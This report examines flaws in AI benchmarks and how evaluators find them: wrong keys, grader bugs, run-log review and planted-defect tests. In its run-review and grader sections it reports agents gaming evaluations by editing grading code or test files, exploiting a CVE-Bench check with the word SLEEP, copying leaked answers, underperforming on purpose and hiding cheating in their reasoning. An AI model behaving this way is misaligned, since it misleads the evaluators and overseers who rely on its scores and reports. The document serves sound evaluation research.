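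These 63 wrong keys mean that at least 1.2% of the questions have a wrong key. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison, and the twelve models unanimously contradicted only 34 of these wrong keys. Adding the 51 that the search missed gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1%. If the search found 40% of all wrong keys, as it did of those 85, the total would be about 158, or 2.9%. Even that estimate is probably too low, because the errors that experts find are likely to be the ones that the models' answers reveal too.

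MMLU-Redux is now mainly of historical interest. Gema, Leang and colleagues published it in 2024 in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, which reported errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. This is compatible with Yue and Vance's much lower figure because it covers a single subject and includes unclear questions as well as wrong keys. Some of the errors were copying mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* describes cases where the original source gives the answer as B and MMLU has C.

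A search for questions where every model disagrees with the answer key misses a wrong key if even one model chooses it. Requiring only ten or eleven models to disagree would catch more of these errors. Like the search by Vendrow and colleagues, this looser search would still miss a wrong key that every model matches. Finding those errors requires checking some of the questions that every model passes.

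*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) did this kind of check outside benchmarking, on four AI systems that searched company filings for financial limits set by lenders. Other AI models read the full text of 220 sampled filings in which all four systems had found no limit, and they found a limit in 16 of them. Every miss came from rules the four systems shared, such as which passages to read, so a fifth system with the same rules would have missed the same limits.

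Agreement against a key also does not prove the key wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight AI candidates all gave the same answer. That answer was wrong according to the published keys 13% of the time on MedQA and 79% on the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of those keys may be faulty, but most probably are not. Yue and Vance's models were almost always right when they agreed against the key, perhaps because MMLU's questions are easy for them. On harder material, agreement is only a reason to look at the question. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three GPQA questions that found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one.

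### Statistical flags

Truong and colleagues choose items for review by looking at the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Their method begins with the usual assumption that a model's total score sums up its ability. From this they derive the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the chance that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}},$$

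where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the item's difficulty. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every item, so models that do well on one item should tend to do well on the others. The correlation between any two items, measured across many models, should therefore not be negative. An item that correlates negatively with the rest is one that weaker models tend to get right and stronger models wrong, which is what a wrong key would produce.

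For example, an item in AIR-Bench, a safety test, asks in heavy slang for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. The system is supposed to avoid the stereotype. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and scored higher than models that understood the request.

Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest precision, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) presents 84% as the result across all nine, but the paper gives it as the maximum. The method also found 16 invalid questions in GSM8K that Vendrow and colleagues had missed in their earlier revision.

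The statistics don't show whether a question is flawed or what the flaw is. A sound question can correlate negatively with the rest if it needs a different skill, so experts still have to read it. In a Thai-language exam, one question asked for the number of nouns in a passage, and none of the options was right. A native speaker worked out that the software used to scan the original had misread the Thai numeral for 7 as the similar-looking numeral for 3.

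Reliable correlations also need a varied set of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Even then, an item that every model passes or every model fails has no correlation with anything, because its results do not vary. This method would therefore miss the 107 medical questions that all twelve models failed, although many of their keys are doubtful. Searching for items where every model disagrees with the key can catch these, so the two methods work best together.

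### Automated auditors

Benchmarks for agents are harder to check than lists of questions because a flaw may lie in a mismatch between two files that each look fine. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and computing environment together. The model works out what the task requires, checks whether the solution and grading script match it, and looks for missing information or software. It then merges findings that a single repair would fix and rates its confidence in each one, but people make the final decision.

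On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, this process found 12 flaws that the benchmark's authors confirmed. The instructions for one task called for chemical structures in a standard notation, but the grading script searched for drug names. Nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark before its release.

BenchGuard's most quoted result, 83.3%, is its recall, the share of known flaws that it found. Experts had independently revised some tasks in a checked 50-task subset of BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and their revisions covered 24 separate issues. Together, five language models running BenchGuard found 20 of these. With only 24 issues, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 93%. The figure is easily mistaken for precision, which Tu and colleagues did not measure because a finding missing from the experts' list could be either a false alarm or a flaw the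 experts had overlooked.

The table sets this beside the other methods. The benchmarks and definitions differ, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Method | Precision: flagged items that proved flawed | Recall: known flaws that it found |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models oppose the key, MMLU | 63 of 69, with 6 unresolved | 34 of 85 |
| Statistical flags, best of nine benchmarks | 42 of 50 | Depends on how many items experts inspect |
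| Jin and Zhu's agent, BIRD Mini-Dev | 228 of 274 | 138 of 161 |
| Jin and Zhu's agent, Spider 2.0-Snow | 70 of 79 | No earlier audit to compare with |
| BenchGuard, BIXBench | Not measured | 20 of 24 |

Automated checks are cheap enough to run on every item. BenchGuard's audit of the 50 tasks cost less than $15 with all five models, and Jin and Zhu's agent cost $0.44 per BIRD example. It makes sense for benchmark authors to run such a tool on everything, then have experts check the items it flags and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many flaws it missed.

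### When the experts are wrong

Answer keys written by experts can still be wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit of that benchmark, a set of very hard academic questions, by the research group FutureHouse. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading. The benchmark's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

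Models are now good enough at physics that their disagreement with an expert's solution is a useful clue that the benchmark may be at fault. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed problems from their own fields in six benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 came from a faulty question or reference solution, 95 from a grader that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 from the model itself.

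Physicists later reviewed all 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, which specialists had written on the theory of solids and liquids. They found 30 faulty, repaired 29 and dropped one. One problem in another benchmark, CritPt, required calculating the energy of a system of magnetic spins but didn't specify which of two common conventions to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Whoever wrote the problem had presumably used one convention so often that stating it seemed unnecessary.

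The corrected keys are also expert judgments and may contain new mistakes. The MMLU-Redux reviewers and Vendrow et al. happened to relabel the same 100 mathematics questions, and their results differed slightly.

For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a preliminary run. They removed the faulty ones, but faulty questions that the model had answered correctly at least once stayed in. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 of 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing failed questions raises a score even if no answers are regraded. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116.

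Selecting questions by one model's failures may also favour that model. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points on these physics questions, but shrank from 7.5 to 2.0 points on CMT-Benchmark, where the physicists reviewed every problem. Both sets are too small to establish whether the selection caused this difference, but it is safer to also review the questions the model passed, or at least a random sample of them.

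### From an error rate to a score

A faulty item affects a system's score only if it changes the verdict on that system's answer, so the share of faulty items does not show how far the score is off. In the medical audit, removing all 125 questions with doubtful keys raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and barely changed their order. On GSM8K, where about 5% of questions are invalid, correcting the benchmark moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. The same share of faulty items can reorder models that score within a point or two of each other without changing the order of models whose scores are far apart.

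Finding the error in a score requires regrading the system's answers, because a count of faulty questions can miss much of that error. On CritPt, for example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on the benchmark's 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions, so their physicists derived new ones for 56 of the problems. With the wording unchanged, the model scored 82.6% on those 56 under the new solutions and a different grader. After the physicists repaired the faulty problems and dropped two, it scored 87.5%. The two sets of problems are not identical, but most of the 55-point rise came before anyone changed a question.

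## Review of recorded runs

Reviewers can read the records of a system's runs to learn how it passed or failed. Re-checking questions and answer keys reveals flaws in the benchmark but doesn't show how a system got its result. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and a fault at any step can determine whether it passes.

### What a run record holds

Kirgis and colleagues divide a run record, or log, into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are what the agent has at the start: the task's instructions and rules, the scaffold's tools and settings, and any standing instructions from the model's developer. The execution is a loop in which the model writes some text, often including its reasoning, and calls a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page. The environment returns a result or an error message, and the loop continues until the agent stops or hits a limit on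 time, steps or cost. The outputs are the final answer or end state, the material the grader received, the criteria it applied and its verdict.

Which parts of the record a reviewer needs depends on the question. For example, a reviewer checking whether an agent cheated needs the full instructions, because the task may have allowed what looks like a shortcut.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation of agents requires this kind of review, because very different runs can end in the same result. For example, an agent may fix a bug because it understood the problem or because it found the official fix, and it may fail because it lacks the skill or because it lacks a tool. They argue that building better benchmarks can't replace this review, because nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer.

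Kirgis and colleagues also answer the objection that a success should count however the agent achieved it. They argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the environment. This is convincing for tricks that work only on the test's own software. It is less convincing for looking up an existing solution, which a user might welcome. Kirgis and colleagues accept that such successes show some capability, though not the one the benchmark is meant to measure.

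### Finding the cause of a verdict

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed failed runs by agents that operate websites and desktop software. They sorted the runs into real failures by the agent, false fails, broken tasks and cases where the record had too little detail to tell.

On WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five book recommendations a task required, but the grader marked the answer wrong. On AssistantBench, a set of research questions to be answered on the live web, an agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, both problems with the environment. A task in OSWorld, a test of desktop skills, required the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data. On WorkArena, a test of office software, the agent caused its own failure by clicking "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page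 kept showing "No Results".

The scaffold or harness can also cause a failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluators who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% just by installing software packages that its default scaffold lacked. The example is in a catalogue the researchers compiled from hundreds of logs and from other evaluators' reports.

| Cause | Effect on score | Example from run records |
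|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the answers | Too high | Web agents came across the benchmark's dataset online and copied from it |
| Shortcut | Too high | An agent "reproduced" a scientific figure without running the code |
| Tampering with the evaluation | Too high | Agents altered the code that marked them |
| Missing or faulty tools | Too low | Tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations |
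| Conflicting instructions | Too low | The benchmark told the agent to abstain, but the scaffold encouraged it to return as much as possible |
| Grading fault | Too low | A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% |
| Refusal | Too low | Models declined cyberattack tasks or quietly stopped working on them |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer some science questions wrongly |

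The catalogue shows that each of these things happens, but it can't show how often, or whether overestimates or underestimates are more common, because evaluators tend to publish the striking cases.

### ELT-Bench-Verified

Counting the faults in one benchmark's runs gives firmer numbers, but they depend heavily on the unit counted. In ELT-Bench, agents load data from several sources into a warehouse and then write queries that reshape it into specified tables. The 100 tasks require 203 tables in total, and an agent's score on the reshaping stage is the share of these tables in which every column matches the ground truth.

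In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent loaded the data correctly in 96 tasks but got only 46 tables right. In 81 tasks it produced tables with at least one mismatched column, and these tables contained 660 mismatches in total.

For each mismatch, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, searched for a query that reproduced the ground truth exactly. It found one for 630 columns, and comparing that query with the agent's showed where they differed. A data engineer then read every report and attributed each mismatch to the agent or the benchmark. Three annotators repeated this for a random sample of 50 columns and agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

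The benchmark was at fault for 218 of the 660 columns, or 33.0%:

- In 156, the grader rejected an equivalent answer. For one country's growth rate, the agent wrote 0.0441 and the ground truth was 4.41, meaning per cent.
- In 32, the description was unclear. One column asked for a football team's wins in "the 2010 season", but football seasons span two calendar years.
- In 30, no reasonable query could produce the ground truth. One column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but it marked those of two users who ranked about 306th by reputation.

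Of the 81 tasks, 67 (82.7%) contained at least one benchmark error, but only 12 (14.8%) contained benchmark errors and no agent errors. Correcting the benchmark could turn only those 12 from fails into passes, because a task fails if any column is wrong and the other 55 also contained agent errors. After correction, the number of tasks with every column right rose from 9 to 18. The rise was probably less than 12 because Zanoli and colleagues left the unclear descriptions alone, reasoning that agents should be able to cope with ambiguity.

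The score counts tables, so it can also rise when one table in a failed task becomes correct. Correcting the benchmark raised the score from 46 to 66 tables, or from 22.66% to 32.51%. The 20 extra tables are 15% of the 136 that had mismatches, about the same as the share of tasks with only benchmark errors. If 82.7% were the share of failures caused only by benchmark errors, the score would have risen to about 78%.

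Most of the gain came from repairing the grader, which by itself raised the total to 61 tables. Removing only the 30 columns with unusable ground truth raised it to 50. Zanoli and colleagues removed those columns instead of correcting them because three engineers who each wrote their own queries for the columns agreed only 57.8% of the time.

A second agent used the same model with a different scaffold, and its score rose from 41 tables to 66. The benchmark's faults had therefore lowered its score by more than the first agent's, and they accounted for the whole gap between the two scores.

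### Failed runs on computer-use benchmarks

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 failed runs from five benchmarks. Two AI models reviewed every run. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on. The final labels were 122 real failures, 16 false fails (10.7%), 7 broken tasks (4.7%) and 5 unclear cases. The 95% interval for the share of false fails runs from 6.7% to 16.6%.

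These percentages are shares of failures, not points on a score. If a system scores 40% and 10.7% of its failures are false, correcting them raises its score by 6.4 points.

The number of grading errors a review finds also depends on what the record contains. When Dong and colleagues hid the screenshots from the two AI reviewers, one detected 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10. A text log may show that an agent clicked a button but not what appeared on the screen. The grader of a benchmark that saves only text can therefore seem more accurate than it is.

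The samples for each benchmark are too small to rank the benchmarks. The table's last column gives 95% intervals, calculated from the counts, for the share of fail verdicts that were wrong for either reason.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | False fails | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 10–42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 5–32% |
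| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 10–42% |

The review found no wrong verdicts on WorkArena, but the true rate could still be one in eight. The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. All five wrong verdicts on WebArena came from the grader, and all five on AssistantBench came from the live web.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

The four reviewers in the computer-use audit disagreed about how often the benchmarks gave wrong verdicts. On the 104 runs that all four labelled, the two AI models found wrong verdicts in 7.7% and 13.5%, and the two human groups in 13.5% and 20.2%. These runs included every run on which the models had disagreed, so reviewers would probably agree more on a typical set. Even so, an audit with a single reviewer could easily have reported half or twice the rate.

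Log analysis is supposed to check unreliable AI judges, but it can rely on AI judges itself. Kirgis and colleagues defend this by arguing that looking for one specified behaviour in a record is much easier than carrying out the task. Their review of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks partly supports this argument. They began with tasks that agents almost never passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two AI models read the failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the reference answer, and people then checked every task.

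The human reviewers found 25 flawed tasks. One model had flagged 23 of these and the other 24, but they had also flagged 12 and 9 sound tasks, respectively. A separate human review by a team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. The AI reviewers missed few of the flaws that the human reviewers found, but about three in ten of their flags were wrong. An evaluator who corrected scores based only on an AI reviewer's flags would excuse many real failures.

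### Why checking only failures raises scores

All three reviews started from failed runs. A reviewer who reads only failed runs can change a fail to a pass but not the reverse, so the corrected score can't be lower than the original.

Suppose an agent correctly solves 57 of 100 tasks. The grader wrongly fails 6 of these and wrongly passes 9 of the other 43, so the agent scores 60, which is 3 points too high. If reviewers check only the 40 failures and make no mistakes, they find the 6 wrongly failed tasks and raise the score to 66, which is 9 points too high. If they also checked the passes, they would bring the score down to 57.

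In the earlier notation, reviewing every failure adds back the $mp$ that false fails had taken away, so the score becomes

$$q + mp = p + a(1-p).$$

If a review corrects every false fail but no false passes, the resulting score is above the true rate $p$ whenever the grader makes any false passes. If the two kinds of error had been cancelling out, the review removes the false fails that were keeping the score down.

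Removing failed tasks also raises scores, as it did with the physics questions. Kirgis and colleagues report the share of airline tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts. Excluding the 25 flawed tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents averaged only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Removing those tasks would have raised the score just as much if they had been sound, so the increase is not evidence that they were flawed. The AI reviewers also had instructions to stop if a run had passed, so this search could not find the airline tasks that an agent passes by returning nothing.

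Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't detect false passes. Zanoli and colleagues had engineers check 15 of the 1,572 columns that both the old and the new grader accepted, and all 15 were right. With a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as about 20%, but it is probably far lower, since a wrong query rarely happens to reproduce a whole column. The engineers also checked 15 columns that both graders rejected and considered at least 7 equivalent to the ground truth, so the corrected ELT-Bench score may still be too low.

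In a two-sided audit, reviewers check random samples of both passes and failures and report the error rate for each. Counting the runs that remain unclear first as passes and then as failures gives upper and lower bounds on the score.

### Passes that were not earned

Reviewing passes can greatly lower a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited the runs of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When models were given no instruction against cheating, more than a third of all passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated.

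Such passes are hard to find. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes using a language model to read whole runs and flag actions that were outside the task's scope or against its rules. The institute tested this monitor on cases that people had already found. Because the monitor still misses some cases, the institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds and also has people read the runs behind its published capability results. Asking the tested models was unreliable, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

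*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on a reviewer's judgment and gives dependable counts for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others.

A cheating attempt doesn't always affect the score. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to count a behaviour separately in passed and failed runs, because shortcuts that occur almost entirely in failed runs don't inflate the score. Even in a passed run, the agent might have succeeded without the shortcut. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) points out that when an agent comes across the answer while working, the record shows that it saw the answer, but not that its success depended on it.

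To test whether models relied on answers they found, researchers gave them the same questions with either the correct answer or a wrong one planted in the same source. Success rates were 19 to 26 points higher with the correct answer, so the models relied on what they found. But some had answered correctly with nothing planted, so an evaluator who counts every suspicious pass as a fail will tend to make the score too low.

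### Systems exploit graders at different rates

An exploitable grader inflates the scores of systems that exploit it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

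Suppose two models each truly solve half of a benchmark's tasks. On the other half, one passes by cheating 0.8% of the time and the other 62.8% of the time. The first scores 50.4% and the second 81.4%, a gap of 31 points between equally able models. Real gaps will usually be smaller, because many cheating attempts fail. The rates can't be used to correct scores on another benchmark, because Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to measure cheating and, as Faisal explains, its definition covers overstepping the limits of a task as well as fooling the scorer.

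The spread was much narrower in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for four of the models, over 475 runs each. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and it attributes the differences largely to how developers train the models, so an evaluator can't estimate a model's cheating rate from its ability.

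An exploit can narrow the gap between two systems even when both have equal access to it, as equal grader error rates do. In Luo and Peng's experiment, the larger of two Qwen models led the smaller by 5.0 points when neither could find the answers. When both could, the larger was 0.6 points behind, a difference small enough to be chance. Subtracting the same amount from both scores would not have restored the lead, so reviewers have to sample each system's passes separately.

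## Experiments on the grader

A review of recorded runs can find only the grading mistakes that some system has already triggered. In an experiment, researchers choose the grader's inputs and know the correct verdict for each in advance, so they can find mistakes before any system triggers them.

### Four designs

The simplest experiment is to run a trivial agent, a program without the tested ability, on the benchmark. The agent's true success rate $p$ is 0, so the earlier formula $q = (1-m)p + a(1-p)$ reduces to $q = a$. Its score is therefore the rate at which the benchmark passes attempts that should fail.

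Running a known correct solution gives $p = 1$ and $q = 1-m$, so every fail points to a grader that rejects correct work or a task that nobody can complete.

Both results apply only to the attempts tested. A grader that passes an empty reply may still fail a real agent's wrong answer, and a grader that accepts the author's solution may still reject a correct one that uses a different method.

Researchers test a benchmark's checks by deliberately breaking the grader, for instance by making it pass everything, and seeing whether the checks detect the defect. Software engineers call this fault injection. Without it, when the checks find no problems, researchers can't tell whether the grader is sound or the checks are weak.

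Researchers find the bias in a real system's score by repairing the grader and rescoring the same attempts. Any change in the score then comes from the repair, whereas running the system again could change the score for other reasons. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how OSWorld's developers fixed about 300 reported problems, mostly by changing graders. They also moved the benchmark to new infrastructure and reran the agents, so comparing the old and new scores doesn't isolate the effect of the old graders.

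### Scoring without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues tried two trivial agents on τ-bench. The first returned nothing, and scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. The second printed the whole database. It passed the same tasks, plus those where the grader only checks for text copied from the database, and scored 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. Requiring an agent to succeed on every repeated run doesn't lower these scores, because both agents always do the same thing.

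On WebArena, an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the tasks, because the correct answer to some tasks is "N/A" and the language model that judges them accepts an empty reply. The judge can also get simple sums wrong. One task asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which total 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's grading faults raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

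The most extreme result is the 100% score on SWE-Lancer, achieved by overwriting the test files, but it only shows what an agent could score by cheating. If no agent in a published comparison changed the test files, the flaw did not inflate the scores in that comparison.

The 38% on τ-bench is likewise a floor, the score that an agent with no ability gets. Subtracting it from a real agent's score would overcorrect, because a competent agent passes many of the same tasks legitimately. Suppose an agent passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks, including 17 of the 19 that an empty reply would pass. On 14 of those 17 it read the fare rules and correctly refused, and on the other 3 it got stuck and changed nothing. Its score of 60% should then be 54%, but subtracting the floor would give 22%.

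A real agent can score lower than an empty reply. The GPT-4o agent scored 35%, so it must have failed some tasks that an empty reply passes, presumably by making changes that the rules forbid.

### Running a known correct solution

Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, all but BIRD, GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld came with solutions that researchers could run through the grader. Some OSWorld tasks use Chrome on live websites, and their graders look for page elements by their internal names. When the websites changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke, so agents that completed them correctly could still fail. Rerunning a reference solution for each task every week would have exposed each break within days.

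Zhu and colleagues write that this fault understated the performance of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points, which matches the share of tasks that were broken (13 of 46, or 28.3%). They attribute the figure to their experiments but give no scores from before and after a repair. The accompanying code repository, uiuc-kang-lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, mentions only the 13 broken tasks.

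The 28 points are best read as a ceiling on the error in the Chrome section, because UI-TARS would lose that much only if it could solve all 13 broken tasks. That is unlikely, since XLANG Lab measured UI-TARS at 40.0% on the repaired benchmark. At that rate it would solve about 5 of the 13, and the fault would have lowered its Chrome score by about 11 points. Across all 369 tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, 5 more passes would add 1.4 points and all 13 would add 3.5.

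Testing a grader on one reference solution also can't show whether it rejects other correct solutions. One OSWorld task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent that selects both paragraphs at once also changes the empty line between them, while one that formats them separately does not. XLANG Lab now counts both results as correct. A single reference solution would have passed the old grader, so benchmark authors should test several correct solutions that differ in such details.

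### Retesting programs that had passed

The KernelBench result comes from retesting real programs. The benchmark asks for kernels, small programs that perform one calculation on a graphics chip. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but never the size of the arrays or their layout in memory. For each task in the benchmark's first level, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in three kernels and write tests to expose them. They checked these tests by hand, then ran them on a large set of existing kernels and found the overstatement of 31 percentage points.

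Kang (2025), one of the paper's authors, says instead in the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that 31% of the kernels KernelBench had graded correct were wrong. The two versions agree only if nearly all the kernels had passed. If 60% had passed, for example, losing 31% of those passes would lower the score by 19 points.

The size of the error also depends on what the task requires. A kernel that works for only one array size is wrong if the benchmark is meant to test general-purpose code. If the task fixes the size, the kernel may be a correct solution that the new tests wrongly reject.

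### Repairing CVE-Bench

Zhu and several of the same colleagues also built CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications, and found two faults in its grader. The first was in how it checked attacks that extract data through delays. An attacker who can't see a database's contents can send a command that means "if the password starts with A, wait five seconds", and then time the response. The grader searched the database log for the waiting command, SLEEP, but didn't check that the command had run. An agent could therefore pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This fault had raised success rates by 32.5 points.

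The other fault involved attacks that trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, and the agent, which was on the same network, could contact it directly. The researchers became suspicious when agents passed this test consistently in trial runs. After they blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10 points.

The two figures are more informative about real agents than the 100% on SWE-Lancer because they compare success rates before and after a repair. But blocking the server also changes what an agent can do during a run, so part of that fall could come from agents that would have found the real attack without the shortcut.

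### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rescored patches, or code changes, that dozens of agents had submitted for SWE-bench tasks by December 2024 and that had passed the benchmark's tests. GPT-4o wrote extra tests for each task, at an average cost of $1.60. The researchers ran these tests on the agent's patch and on the reference patch from the original software project. Where the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had missed a mistake.

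One task, from the plotting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test removed the x and y values at the same points. An IBM agent's patch dropped missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then differed in length. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x values were missing.

Yu and colleagues also repaired the program that reads test results from the log. When a result spanned two lines, the old program could record a comment as the name of a test and miss the real one.

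| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 | 26 |
| Tasks with misread test names | 164 | 271 |
| False passes found by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| False passes found by the repaired log reader | 64 | 79 |
| False passes in total, each counted once | 176 | 169 |
| Agents that changed rank | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The log reader had misread test names in more than half of the tasks, but repairing it turned few passes into failures. Even on the 23 Lite tasks with inadequate tests, 72% of the passing patches also passed the stronger tests. The average score on Lite fell by about 1.2 points, and no agent's score fell by more than 2.7.

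These small corrections changed so many ranks because the agents' scores were close together. Most of the moves on Lite were swaps between neighbours, some of which had been tied, and no agent moved more than three places in the list. On Verified, Amazon's agent lost seven passes and fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. The runner-up, devlo, lost three and fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, so the two tied. Amazon's lead had been only four tasks out of 500, which was weak evidence that its agent was better even before the correction.

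The flaw affected some agents more than others. On Lite, an IBM agent's score fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, while SWE-agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed at 23.0% and overtook it. Subtracting the average error from every score would have left the IBM agent ahead.

Yu and colleagues retested only patches that had passed, so their correction could only lower scores, whereas reviews that read only failed runs can only raise them. OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified partly to remove tests that reject correct solutions, and had 93 software developers screen the tasks. The developers still overlooked the 26 tasks with inadequate tests, probably because missing tests are hard to notice.

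The method can generate tests only for tasks that at least one agent had passed, about 75% of Lite and 82% of Verified. This doesn't affect the corrected scores, because a task that no agent has passed has no false passes. But the existing tests for the remaining tasks may also be inadequate, and stronger agents could later pass them with incorrect solutions.

### Planting defects in τ-bench's grader

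Chen tested τ-bench's grader with eight checks and then tested the checks with planted defects. Five checks look for side effects:

- Grading must not change the database.
- Grading a run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which runs are graded must not matter.
- If the grader crashes, it must restore the database and report the error.
- After a session ends, the database must still be as the agent left it.

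The other three experiments test the grader on submissions whose correct grade is already known. The grader must fail an agent that does nothing or that only says the right words, pass the reference solution, and accept an alternative spelling of a required answer.

Chen planted 21 versions of seven kinds of defect in each of three graders, two for τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and one for a small artificial benchmark. In 6 of the 63 combinations, Chen's separate test inputs couldn't distinguish the broken grader from the sound one. The checks caught 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarms on the sound graders. Counting the 6 unclear cases, they caught 56 of 63.

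All three misses involved the same defect, one in each grader, which causes the grader to hide its own errors. The crash check can test how a grader recovers only after it detects an error, so it recorded each case as "not applicable" instead of flagging it.

The most valuable check was testing with an agent that does nothing or only says the right words, which caught 15 defects that every other check missed. The reference solution caught no defect that the other checks missed, partly because only one of the seven kinds of defect Chen chose was designed to make the grader too strict.

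Grading the same run twice and comparing only the verdicts caught none of the 57, because a grader can change the database and still return the same verdict. A basic set of checks, which compared database states, recorded actions, repeated verdicts and known answers, caught 34. The full set caught 20 more and took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long.

Chen wrote both the defects and the checks, so the 54 out of 57 result doesn't estimate how many unknown defects the checks would find. All eight checks missed τ-bench's loose number matching, which accepts "540" when the answer is "54". When Chen ran them on a grader with this fault and one without it, the results were identical. None of the known answers was nearly right, so the checks didn't test how the grader handles near misses.

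The method may also be hard to use on other benchmarks. On AppWorld, an independent benchmark, Chen couldn't reconstruct the correct end state outside the benchmark's own software and so couldn't tell how well the checks worked.

### The τ-bench state reset

Chen's checks also catch the real side effect that inflated the τ-bench scores described earlier, which is that the grader leaves the reference solution's changes in the database. The wrong scores came from Chen's external harness, not τ-bench's own runner. The harness graded each run again after the session had ended, so even an agent that had only said goodbye would pass the database check.

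Zhu and colleagues correctly gave τ-bench full marks for clearing leftover data between runs, since the benchmark starts each run with a fresh database. The contamination happens later, between the first grading and the second, so finding it requires checking the grader itself.

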